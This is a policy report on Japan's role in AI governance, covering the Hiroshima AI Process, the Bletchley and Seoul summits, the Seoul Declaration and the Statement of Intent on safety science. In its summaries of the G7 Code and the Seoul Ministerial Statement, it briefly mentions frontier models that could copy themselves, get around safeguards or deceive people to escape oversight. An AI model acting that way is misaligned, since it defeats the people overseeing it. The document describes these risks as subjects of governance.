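# Japan's endorsement of the Seoul Declaration and the Statement of Intent on AI safety science, 21 May 2024

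## Japan's AI diplomacy before the Seoul summit

On 21 May 2024, at the online leaders' session of the AI Seoul Summit, Japan, nine other countries and the European Union endorsed the Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI and its annex, a Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science. Both are political texts that name the governments endorsing them but create no legal duty. Japan had started its own project, the Hiroshima AI Process, a year earlier in the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told the session that the two efforts were complementary, according to *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

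### The Hiroshima AI Process

The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's public release. The Process takes up a few lines of their long communiqué ("The World and Japan" Database, 2023). The leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or video on request, and to hold discussions by the end of the year. The ministers were to work with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that runs practical projects. Suggested topics included copyright, transparency and foreign disinformation. In a speech in Kyoto that October, Kishida said he had proposed the Process himself (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Internet Governance Forum 2023*, 2023).

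The leaders also acknowledged that policy instruments might vary among G7 members. The EU was then working on a binding AI Act, while Japan relied on voluntary guidance, so a single set of G7 rules was unlikely. The leaders instead stressed interoperability, meaning national rules or tests compatible enough for one country to use another's results.

Shared concern about disinformation did much to unite the G7. According to Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023), a report from the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper, the Japanese government surveyed G7 members during the negotiations and found that their main worries about generative AI were false information and the manipulation of public opinion. Taiwan, the European Union and the United States were all due to hold elections in 2024. An aide told the newspaper that Kishida wanted a "guard rail". Kishida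 put an adviser, Hideki Murai, in charge of a cross-ministry team.

The G7 published the main documents, the International Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, on 30 October 2023. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the leaders welcomed both and called on developers to commit to the Code. The two documents share eleven headings. Under each, the Principles give a general statement and the Code adds instructions.

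The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is voluntary and lists eleven actions, of which the first is the most demanding. It recommends that developers test a system at several points in its life, especially before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Developers should check whether a model could make it easier to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or could copy itself or train other models. Under the third action, developers should publish a report with each significant new release, covering their safety evaluations, the model's capabilities and limits, and the results of red-teaming. Under the seventh, they should mark AI-generated content where the technology allows, for instance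 with a watermark, so that people can recognise it. The mark should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. Other actions include securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, sharing information about incidents, and prioritising AI for climate, health and education.

The Code is more specific than most statements of AI principles, but qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "where technically feasible" weaken its commitments. Its one flat prohibition is on developing or deploying systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, but it provides no measure of "substantial" and no body to apply one. Governments may also implement the actions in their own ways. The G7 promised to develop proposals for monitoring tools that would help hold organisations to the Code, but had not fulfilled that promise by the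 Seoul summit. The OECD's Reporting Framework, a voluntary questionnaire for companies, opened only in February 2025.

In December 2023 the G7 digital ministers combined the year's work into the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. Their statement lists four elements: an OECD report on generative AI, the Guiding Principles, the Code, and joint projects, some of them against disinformation. The ministers also extended the Principles from developers to everyone who provides or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate", and added a twelfth principle on digital literacy and responsible use. The work plan attached to the Framework mattered more for Japan. Its first item was to win support from governments outside the G7, which Japan took up the following spring.

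### The Bletchley summit

Two days after the G7 leaders welcomed the Code, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). It focuses on "frontier AI", which the signatories understood as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrow systems of comparable danger. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or failures of control, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary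 of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they also backed a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, the same eleven parties named on the Seoul Declaration. Ten AI companies joined them, none of them Japanese. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's statement from that session, records the governments' plans to invest in their own capacity to test models, to work towards shared testing methods and, in time, shared standards, and to pass results to other countries where that was safe. The governments also recognised a growing role in ensuring that frontier models developed in their own countries were externally evaluated. Because no Japanese company took part,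 the more immediate work for Japan was on methods, and Japan gave its own institute roughly that job three months later.

Kishida joined live online from his office in Tokyo, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Japan Times reported that he promoted the Hiroshima Process, referring to the G7 leaders' statement and announcing that the Comprehensive Policy Framework was due at the end of the year. At the ministers' meeting in Britain, parliamentary vice-minister Takuo Komori spoke about Japan's use of a speech-translation app. He also held bilateral talks with Britain, Italy, the United States and Australia, which covered the next steps for the Hiroshima Process. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) described the talks in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo’s Participation*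 (2023). In the chair's summary, the UK government recorded an expectation among participants that the Hiroshima Principles and Code would "establish a baseline" for frontier developers.

The G7 and Bletchley projects addressed similar dangers, and the first action in the G7's Code covers weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models. But the G7 began with generative AI as a whole, including copyright and fake videos, and ended with instructions to developers. No government had yet arranged to check whether developers followed them. The Bletchley governments concentrated on the most capable models and wrote few instructions for companies, but some of them made testing a task for the state.

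Membership also differed. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), two legal scholars in Japan, see the G7's all-democratic membership as an advantage because it lets the Process serve as a foundation for human rights and the rule of law as well as for safety. That membership also meant that the Hiroshima documents were written without China, which the British had included in their summit.

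### An institute and a set of guidelines

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Kishida announced a Japanese one in December, according to the timeline in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), and the government launched it on 14 February 2024. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-affiliated body, and its first director was Akiko Murakami. *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), lists the institute's provisional tasks as studying criteria and standards for evaluating AI safety, examining evaluation methods, and working with the American and British institutes. The list does not include testing companies' models before release, which Britain had made a job for its own institute.

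J-AISI's place in government also gave it little independence. According to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025), ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations founded it jointly, and the Defence Ministry and the National Police Agency were among those involved. The Cabinet Office and the ministries decide policy and issue directives, and J-AISI carries out the studies. It is best understood as a technical office for the whole government, without regulatory powers.

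On 19 April 2024, MIC and METI published the AI Guidelines for Business, the domestic counterpart to the Code. The two ministries had merged three older sets of guidelines, from 2017, 2019 and 2022, according to METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024). MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the “(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business”* (2024) reports 3,947 opinions from a month of public consultation on the draft.

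The Guidelines cover a much wider group than the Code does. They apply to companies that develop AI, build it into products and services, or merely use it in their business, and to public bodies in any of these roles. They have no legal force and carry no penalties. In *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0* (2024), MIC and METI explained that legislation lags behind the technology and that detailed obligations might hold back innovation in a country that hopes AI will help with a shrinking workforce. They warned, however, that a business whose efforts society judges inadequate may lose opportunities and value. The ministries also wrote that they had taken the Hiroshima Process into account and meant the Guidelines to contribute to it. One part of the text deals specifically with advanced AI systems.

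Some in Kishida's Liberal Democratic Party thought guidance was not enough. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, the party put forward a concept for a basic law on responsible AI in February 2024. The law would target advanced foundation models (large models that can serve many uses) with a significant effect on society. The government still went to Seoul with voluntary guidelines as its main domestic measure.

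Japan had also made modest first progress on interoperability with the United States. Since January 2024, officials from the two countries had been drawing up a "crosswalk" matching the terms and concepts in Japan's business guidelines with those in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) published the first results in April, and considers that the exercise confirmed that the two countries' approaches to AI risk management are interoperable. Countries need a shared vocabulary before they can use each other's test results, but having one is still some way short of doing so.

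### The Friends Group

On 2 May 2024, Kishida took up the outreach item in the G7 work plan by launching the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at a side event of the OECD's annual ministerial meeting in Paris. The voluntary group had 49 countries and regions, many of them OECD members, which he described as "supporting the spirit" of the Process (Kishida, *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, 2024). He did not name them in the speech (Associated Press, *‘We must also confront the dark side of AI’*, Fortune, 2024), but nineteen days later he said in a message to the Seoul session that every government there belonged to the group (Prime Minister's Office of Japan).

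Disinformation was the only risk Kishida singled out in his brief speech. He said AI could help with health care and climate change in ways once unthinkable, but that governments also had to confront its "dark side". He promised a GPAI centre in Tokyo to support technical projects and said Japan would back technology that verifies who originated a piece of content. Members of the Friends Group, he said, would work together to put the Principles and the Code into practice. He also said the Hiroshima documents had already "contributed to reducing specific risks" of generative AI. He gave no example, and the monitoring tools were not yet in place, so it is hard to see how he could have measured any reduction.

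The event lasted about twenty minutes. A Mexican undersecretary and a Singaporean minister spoke for the new members, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joined online, praised the Code and said he hoped the Global South would participate, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Side Event on Generative AI at the OECD Ministerial Council Meeting (Summary)* (2024). Support was easy to give, since joining the group gave a government no commitments it could fail to meet. The number of members still mattered to Japan, because a code that seven governments and the EU had written among themselves now had declared supporters well beyond the G7.

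Outside observers were less enthusiastic. GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the "dark side" of AI* called the details "a bit lacking" and quoted David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group. Boling said Japan wanted to influence how other countries regulate AI but would "nudge countries, not judge countries". He doubted that the Process could produce more than high-level principles of limited value.

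Habuka and Socol de la Osa concede that nobody can enforce guidance like the Code, but argue that it can still work. Companies may adopt it as good governance or because they expect regulation to follow it. Businesses can refer to it in contracts, courts may weigh it when deciding who is liable for harm, and legislators can build it into national law. Most companies developing advanced AI are based in G7 countries, so rules drawn from one common text would spare them from complying several times over.

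Boling undersold the Code's contents, because a developer who follows its first action has to look for particular dangers before releasing a model, which is more than a high-level principle. His argument about the Code's effects was stronger than Habuka and Socol de la Osa's, at least in May 2024. Each of the routes they describe depends on companies, courts or parliaments choosing to take it, and the G7 had not yet given outsiders a common way to tell whether a developer that endorsed the Code was following it.

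## Japan at the summit: the prime minister's video message and the ministers' session

### The leaders' session

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of the United Kingdom co-chaired the leaders' online meeting on 21 May 2024, from 8:30 to 10:12 p.m. Japan time. According to the programme in the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the hosts planned to ask some participants how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments, including how to ensure models were safe. They also wanted to hear about innovation and "inclusivity", which here mostly meant sharing AI's benefits fairly.

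The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan lists nine countries, the EU, the United Nations, the OECD and representatives of AI developers as attendees. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States. Eleven private-sector participants joined, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Samsung Electronics and the South Korean internet company Naver, according to Daum's *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (2024), a Korea Herald article.

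Accounts differ on whether Australia took part in the meeting. The Japanese ministry states that Australia joined only the outcome document, and the office of the Prime Minister of Canada does not list it as an attendee. The Korea Herald and the Italian government count Australia's leader among the participants. The Japanese account is the most specific of the four, and it would explain why Australia's name is on the Declaration if it missed the meeting.

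Kishida took part only through a video message. In the English text, *AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session* (Kishida, 2024), he thanked the two hosts and said he regretted that he could not join in real time. Neither he nor the foreign ministry, in its account of the session, gave a reason, and the government does not appear to have published one since. He had joined the Bletchley summit live from his office six months earlier, so one might suspect that he cared less about this one.

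Little evidence supports that suspicion. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, also sent a recording, published by her government as *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), even though Italy held the G7 presidency that year and had made AI one of its priorities. Kishida was not avoiding Yoon either. Five days later he flew to Seoul and met him, according to *Prime Minister Kishida's Attendance at the Japan-China-ROK Trilateral Summit Meeting* (2024), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. Because he was absent from the AI summit, Kishida could not answer questions or respond to the other leaders.

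### What Kishida told the session

The message is fewer than 400 words long in English. Kishida began by saying that countries urgently had to establish international governance of AI to reduce its risks and make the most of its opportunities. He had used almost the same sentence in Paris on 2 May, when he launched the Friends Group.

He then turned to the Hiroshima AI Process and the Friends Group, which he said included "all those who are represented here in today's session". The governments in his audience had therefore declared support for Japan's project before they heard his views on the summit.

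He turned to the summit itself only after this. He said that its initiatives and the Hiroshima Process were "complementary to one another", and that deeper international discussion of AI safety was essential to get AI developers to carry out the Code.

Kishida ended with what Japan had done at home. He pointed to the new AI Guidelines for Business and said the government would encourage efforts to help a wide range of businesses use AI while dealing with the risks. He also mentioned J-AISI and said Japan would work with international partners towards "interoperable safety evaluation methodologies". This was the closest he came to answering the hosts' question about Bletchley. He did not name Bletchley, whereas Meloni named it twice in her message and praised governments' work there on safety tests.

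The only risk Kishida named was disinformation. He did not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, which had concerned both the G7 and the governments at Bletchley. The foreign ministry's English summary of the message refers only to AI's "risks", without naming disinformation.

Kishida had already warned about disinformation at the Summit for Democracy, which South Korea hosted two months earlier. He said deepfake videos and imitated voices could interfere with people's political choices, Arab News Japan reported. His silence on other dangers may also reflect Japanese opinion. In *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Hitotsubashi University professor Tagui Ichikawa argues that Japan does not share Western anxiety about artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of task) and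 finds the Japanese public relatively optimistic about AI. The paper, which had Japanese government support, came out about a year after the AI summit and does not discuss Kishida's message, so any link between the two is an inference.

Meloni spoke mainly about workers losing their jobs and the middle classes disappearing, and she also left out biological weapons and cyberattacks. This suggests a simpler explanation, that leaders with a few minutes to speak may just have picked the danger voters would recognise. Japan has since given longer lists. At a later international meeting on AI governance, Parliamentary Vice-Minister Onishi said that the risks included misinformation, breaches of privacy and intellectual property, and cyber threats, and that more capable AI was making them worse (*ＡＩガバナンスに関するグローバル・ダイアログ 大西政務官ステートメント*).

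### The Japanese text

The English text, labelled a "provisional translation", makes a stronger claim than the Japanese. In English, Kishida credited the Hiroshima documents with "contributing to the reduction in the specific risks posed by AI". This was also a broader claim than the one in the English version of his Paris speech, where he spoke only of risks related to generative AI. In the Japanese, *ＡＩソウル・サミット 首脳セッション* (2024), he said that work on concrete risk reduction had been under way (取り組んで来ています), which is much easier to defend because it describes an effort without claiming results.

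A smaller difference matters more for Japan's view of the summit. The English sentence about the Code presents international talks on AI safety as a means of getting companies to follow a G7 document. In Japanese, Kishida said the talks were indispensable "also" for that purpose (ためにも). The translators dropped "also", which allows for the talks to have other purposes. The English version therefore puts the summit further below the Hiroshima Process than Kishida did.

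### Partner or rival

Even with the "also" restored, three of the five paragraphs in the main part of the message refer to the Hiroshima Process by name. It is unclear whether Kishida was describing two projects that fit together or defending his own against a newer one.

The two fit together in substance. The Code asks for testing but does not set out detailed methods, which the new safety institutes were meant to work on. If J-AISI and its partners could agree on how to test whether a model helps with weapons, developers would have a method to follow and outsiders would have some basis for judging them. Kishida did not say this explicitly, but it is the most natural meaning of "complementary".

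Like Japan, other governments brought up work in other forums. South Korea's presidential office expected the summit to consolidate earlier efforts, including the Hiroshima Process, according to the Korea Herald. The Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, mentioned work in the G7, the OECD, the United Nations and GPAI during the session. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders supported putting the Hiroshima Code into operation, as the translation by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *安全、革新的で包摂的なＡＩのためのソウル宣言* (2024), shows. Tom Ramage of the Korea Economic Institute of America listed this among the Declaration's priorities in *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*.

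That support is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight of the Declaration's eleven parties were the G7 countries and the EU, which had produced the Code. Only Australia, South Korea and Singapore were outside that group.

The argument that Japan was protecting its initiative starts with the number of similar initiatives. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, in CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, wrote of a "crowded landscape" of AI diplomacy and saw some merit in the complaint that Seoul's wider agenda diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. The wider agenda also brought the summits closer to the subjects that the Hiroshima Process covered. Habuka and Socol de la Osa asked how the Process could add value beyond efforts such as the Bletchley Declaration.

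Japan had particular reasons to worry about that question. In Ichikawa's account, it cannot set de facto standards as the United States, an AI superpower, can, or drive global standardisation as the EU does, so it has concentrated on getting other countries to agree on core principles that make their different rules compatible. If Ichikawa is right, the Hiroshima documents were one of Japan's few sources of influence over AI rules, and Japan stood to lose some of that influence if the summits made the documents look redundant.

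Japan's leaders kept bringing up the Hiroshima Process at AI summits, as Kishida had already done at Bletchley. In February 2026, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi sent a video message to the AI summit in India announcing a Friends Group meeting in Tokyo, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March*. *AI Diplomacy*, the foreign ministry's overview of its AI work, puts the Hiroshima Process first and the summits second.

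The defensive motive is an inference from what Japanese leaders chose to emphasise, and "promoting" is probably a better word than "protecting". Japan had set up a safety institute within months of Bletchley, and Kishida supported the Seoul summit's aims without reservation. A government trying to hold the summits back would have been unlikely to do either. But Kishida did not say whether anyone would use J-AISI's methods to check if companies were following the Code. Without some such link, the two projects could run for years without helping each other much.

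### The ministers' session

The ministers met in person in Seoul the next day, 22 May. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, and Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, co-chaired the session. Japan sent Shoji Nishida, the parliamentary vice-minister for internal affairs and communications, who held the same rank as the official it had sent to Bletchley.

Nishida attended both of the day's sessions. In the first, on strengthening AI safety, he presented J-AISI and said it would work with international partners to establish an interoperable standard for assessing AI risk, according to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. A "standard" was slightly more ambitious than the evaluation methods Kishida had spoken of, though the ministry's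 summary may not preserve Nishida's exact words. He also told the meeting that Kishida had announced the progress of the Friends Group. The second session dealt with energy use, jobs and the mass production of false information, and the ministry records no remarks by him there. Nishida also met Stefan Schnorr, a state secretary in Germany's digital ministry, to discuss the future of the Hiroshima Process and the summit's results.

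Japan, 26 other countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. This group was much broader than the eleven parties to the leaders' Declaration and included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not adopt the statement. According to Allen and Adamson, the hosts had not invited China to the leaders' session.

The ministers were far more specific about danger than Kishida had been. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), available in "The World and Japan" Database, they recognised two ways frontier models could pose severe risks. A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. It might also escape human oversight, for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without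 permission.

The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, the levels at which risks from frontier AI models would become severe if nobody took measures against them. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of dangerous frontier models developed in their own countries. The wording is cautious ("recognize", "plan", "aim"), and no government promised to stop a model that crossed a threshold.

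The passage on safety institutes was the closest to Japan's own aims. The ministers planned for their institutes to share good practice and evaluation datasets "as appropriate", and to work together on testing guidelines. Like Kishida and Nishida, they wanted this work to be interoperable, and added that testing methods had to take account of different cultures and languages. That matters in Japan because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Japanese.

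Much of the rest of the Statement concerned innovation and inclusion, including low-power chips, access to AI resources for small firms and help for developing countries. The ministers did not mention the Hiroshima Process or disinformation in it, although disinformation had been on the agenda that day and was the one risk Kishida had named the evening before.

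## What Japan endorsed: the Declaration and the Statement of Intent

The Seoul Declaration, which the leaders agreed, mentions the Hiroshima Process in two of its nine paragraphs. Its annex, the Statement of Intent, does not mention the process, and neither does the text their ministers agreed a day later. The Statement of Intent covers the kind of technical work Japan had set up J-AISI to do.

### Three linked goals

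In the English text of the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2024), the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and wanted international talks on AI governance to cover all three. They did not define these terms. Judging by the later paragraphs, safety mostly means research, specialised institutes and rules that match the level of risk, while innovation means letting AI and human creativity strengthen each other. Inclusivity is the broadest of the three and includes digital divides between and within countries, linguistic and gender diversity, and a wider range of people in discussions about AI rules.

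South Korea had settled on these goals before the meeting. Wang Yun-jong, a security official in the presidential office, told reporters on 20 May that the leaders would probably name all three in their agreement (Nam, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*). At the session, President Yoon presented them as the core values of AI (The Asia Business Daily, *President Yoon*).

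The balance suited Japan, whose ministries had worried that detailed obligations might hold back innovation. But the goals can conflict. A government that delays the release of a risky model puts safety ahead of innovation, and the leaders gave no guidance on when to do that.

The leaders also said little about the risks themselves, referring only to a "broad range of risks". Nam reported that a senior official in Seoul had expected "noticeable progress" since Bletchley in defining the risks and deciding how to assess them. The leaders' ministers came closer to that the next day.

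### The Hiroshima Process in the Declaration

Paragraph 3 matters most for Japan. The leaders began it by recognising the importance of interoperability between national AI frameworks, in line with a "risk-based approach", which means stricter rules where the danger is greater. The EU was relying on binding law, Japan on voluntary guidelines and the United States on executive orders. The leaders wanted these approaches to work together, but none promised to change anything at home.

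The leaders also said they "continue to focus on supporting" putting the Hiroshima Code of Conduct into operation. "Continue" somewhat overstates the past involvement of three of the eleven parties, which had not written the Code. Japan still gained from having governments outside the G7 describe themselves as existing supporters. The leaders did not say what form the support would take, so it could range from a friendly speech to pressure on companies.

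At the end of paragraph 3, the leaders "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made to coincide with the summit. In diplomatic texts, to note something is to acknowledge that it exists without approving it.

The Commitments are more concrete than anything the leaders promised. According to AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models before the next summit, in France. Each company would set thresholds above which it would regard severe risks as intolerable, and explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", a promise the UK government highlighted in its press release. Each company would thus have the measure of risk that the Code lacks, though it would write its own.

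None of the sixteen was Japanese. South Korea had Naver and Samsung Electronics, China had Zhipu.ai, and the United Arab Emirates had two members. The page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, but its update note does not name them.

This absence puts Japan at a practical disadvantage. The companies promised to seek advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their "home governments" where appropriate, and to share with them some details too sensitive to publish. Japan was not the home government of any original member, because none had its headquarters there, so it would have to persuade foreign companies to treat it as a trusted outsider.

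In paragraph 4, the leaders supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes and "supervisory bodies", a list that leaves room for very different institutions. They would also "strive" to promote cooperation on safety research through networks. Allen and Adamson noted that the EU had suggested that the office it created under the AI Act would do the job of a safety institute.

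The other reference to the Hiroshima Process is in paragraph 8, where the leaders aim to work more closely with other international projects. They list the UN, G7, G20, OECD, Council of Europe and GPAI, then "acknowledge" the Friends Group. In the same sentence they "welcome" the OECD's updated AI principles and a UN General Assembly resolution on AI. "Acknowledge" is the weaker verb, perhaps because the Friends Group was very new and had produced little.

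### Did the Declaration support Kishida's claim?

Kishida had called the summit and the Hiroshima Process complementary. Paragraphs 3 and 8 show that the other leaders saw no conflict between them and were willing to include Japan's project in the summit's main text. This support is useful, but it does not show that the projects help each other. The Code and the Commitments appear in consecutive sentences with no explanation of how they relate. The leaders did not ask safety institutes to develop tests for the Code, or companies to treat their new frameworks as a way of carrying it out.

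The Commitments themselves provide better evidence. Alongside their promises on thresholds, the companies affirmed a list of current best practices: internal and external red-teaming, protection of unreleased model weights, ways for users to recognise AI-generated material, public reports on what models can and cannot do, and the use of AI to help address the world's greatest challenges. All of these have close counterparts in the G7's Code, so a company that kept its Seoul promises would already be following much of it.

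The law firm Freshfields notes that major technology companies had also signed up to voluntary principles that the White House promoted in 2023, so the overlap does not prove that the companies took the list from Hiroshima.

It is also unclear who put the Hiroshima references into paragraphs 3 and 8 of the Declaration. The text does not show who drafted those paragraphs, and neither the Japanese foreign ministry's account nor the Korean press reports name anyone. Japan is the obvious candidate, but any of the other G7 governments might have proposed the wording.

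### The Statement of Intent

The Statement of Intent is about how governments learn whether AI systems are safe. The leaders began by linking it to the testing session at Bletchley and said cooperation should rest on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". They then praised the public institutions that research, test or write guidance on the safety of "commercially and publicly available AI systems". That phrase seems to leave out military systems, and perhaps models that companies use only internally.

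In points 2.1 and 2.2, the leaders acknowledged that policy needs reliable, interdisciplinary and reproducible evidence. They intended to use shared assessments, such as the International AI Safety Report led by Yoshua Bengio, to guide and align their policies "where appropriate" and in line with their own frameworks. Japan could therefore accept the report's account of a danger and still respond with voluntary guidance where the EU would use law.

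In point 2.3 the leaders turned to compatible methods, Japan's main interest. The Japanese and British institutes might both test whether a model helps people make a toxin, one by giving the model a chemistry exam and the other by watching novices attempt laboratory tasks with its help. Neither could do much with the other's score. The leaders approached this problem very cautiously, expressing an "intent to take steps toward fostering" common understanding, including by "endeavoring to promote" interoperability.

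The steps come in point 2.4, which lists seven:

- making use of existing initiatives
- strengthening each other's capacity for research, testing and guidance
- sharing information about models, including their capabilities, limits and risks
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging evaluations, datasets and the criteria that go with them, or creating them jointly
- setting up shared technical resources
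- promoting research security, which broadly means protecting sensitive work from theft or interference

The leaders qualified the sharing of model information and the exchange of evaluations with the word "appropriate". Either could require a government to disclose secrets, since companies may give an institute access to a model in confidence, and a good test of whether a model has dangerous knowledge can contain some of that knowledge. The caution is reasonable, but it also gives a reluctant government an easy excuse not to share.

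In point 2.5 the leaders said they intended to coordinate their efforts, set priorities, report progress and promote international standards, but they did not say when or to whom they would report. In point 3 they stated a "shared ambition" to develop an international network among "key partners", whom they did not name. Computer Weekly reported that the governments had "agreed to launch" a network, which is firmer than the leaders' own wording.

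### No treaty, and few firm verbs

Neither text is a treaty, and neither sets deadlines or a budget for its commitments or creates a body to monitor compliance or penalise failure. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that ten countries and the EU "signed" the Declaration, although the published text has no signature lines. The UK government labels its version, *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), a "policy paper".

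Governments have fairly settled habits for writing non-binding texts. The US government's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", to prefer phrases such as "intend to", and to write "participants" instead of "parties". The Seoul texts follow that advice. They do not include the explicit disclaimer of legal duties that the guidance suggests may be useful, but the rest of the wording leaves little doubt that they are non-binding.

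Under Japan's procedures, an endorsement is a much lighter commitment than a treaty. The Government of Japan's *Reply to the questionnaire on “Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval”* (2026) describes two ways to conclude a treaty. The Diet, Japan's parliament, must approve a treaty that requires legislation or money outside the approved budget, or that is politically important enough to need ratification. The Cabinet can conclude other treaties itself, after the foreign ministry has consulted the government's legal bureau. The government publishes both kinds in the official gazette, and the constitution requires Japan to observe them faithfully. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan described the Seoul texts as "outcome documents".

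In *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*, Australia's foreign ministry describes non-binding documents like the Declaration as a way to "embody a political commitment" without legal rights or obligations. If Japan broke its word, other governments could complain or cooperate less, but they could not take it to court over the Declaration.

Within these limits, the promises vary in strength, and their verbs are the best guide to which ones the leaders meant to be held to. The provisional translation from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is firmer than the English in two places and softer in one.

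| English wording | What it applies to | What it amounts to | Japanese wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "note" | The companies' Commitments | No promise | 留意する: about the same |
| "support" | Efforts to create or expand institutes | Backing, with no amount or form of help | 支持し: about the same |
| "may include" | The seven steps in 2.4 | A menu of options | 含む, "include": stronger |
| "intend to coordinate" | Joint work in 2.5 | A plan | 連携する, "coordinate": stronger |
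| "shared ambition" | The network | A hope with a clear object | 願い, "wish": softer |

A Japanese reader could fairly conclude that the seven steps were part of the agreement, whereas the English text presents them as possibilities. The translation also renders research "security" as 安全性, which is closer to "safety" and blurs the point about theft. These differences don't change what Japan accepted, because the ministry marked its translation as provisional, but they do affect what the Japanese public could expect of the government.

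In the two texts, the leaders say flatly that they "will" do something only in paragraph 7 of the Declaration, where they promise to bring a wide range of international stakeholders into conversations about AI governance. That promise is among the easiest to keep, since one well-attended conference might fulfill it.

### One step in practice

The reference to the exchange or joint creation of evaluations is a useful example for judging how much can be inferred from the wording. An evaluation usually consists of a set of tasks, instructions for running them on a model, and criteria for scoring the answers.

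Japan would clearly keep its word if J-AISI and a foreign institute wrote a set of dangerous requests in Japanese and English, agreed on what counts as a refusal, and both ran the test on the same model. It would also keep its word by giving a partner a finished test with its scoring rules and receiving another in return, since the leaders wrote of an "exchange" and of reciprocity.

Partial fulfilment is easier to imagine. J-AISI might share test questions without the scoring rules, or hold a workshop on testing that produces no shared test. Publishing a guide to evaluation would help foreign institutes make tests, but would not give them one. The crosswalk between Japanese and American risk-management terms is also helpful, but it is not a test either.

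If J-AISI built tests only for its own use and took no interest in anyone else's, Japan would be ignoring the step. Japan could still reply that the governments "may" take the step, and only "where appropriate", though the ministers' "plan" to share evaluation datasets makes that defence look a little weaker. An outsider might be unable to tell whether Japan was ignoring the step, because institutes have good reasons to keep some tests secret.

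### Was the vagueness necessary?

Computer Weekly judged that the Declaration mainly repeated what governments had said at Bletchley, with some additions, including a call for interoperable rules. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada cited South Korea's failure to pass its own AI law before the summit as a reminder of how hard it is to turn pledges into action.

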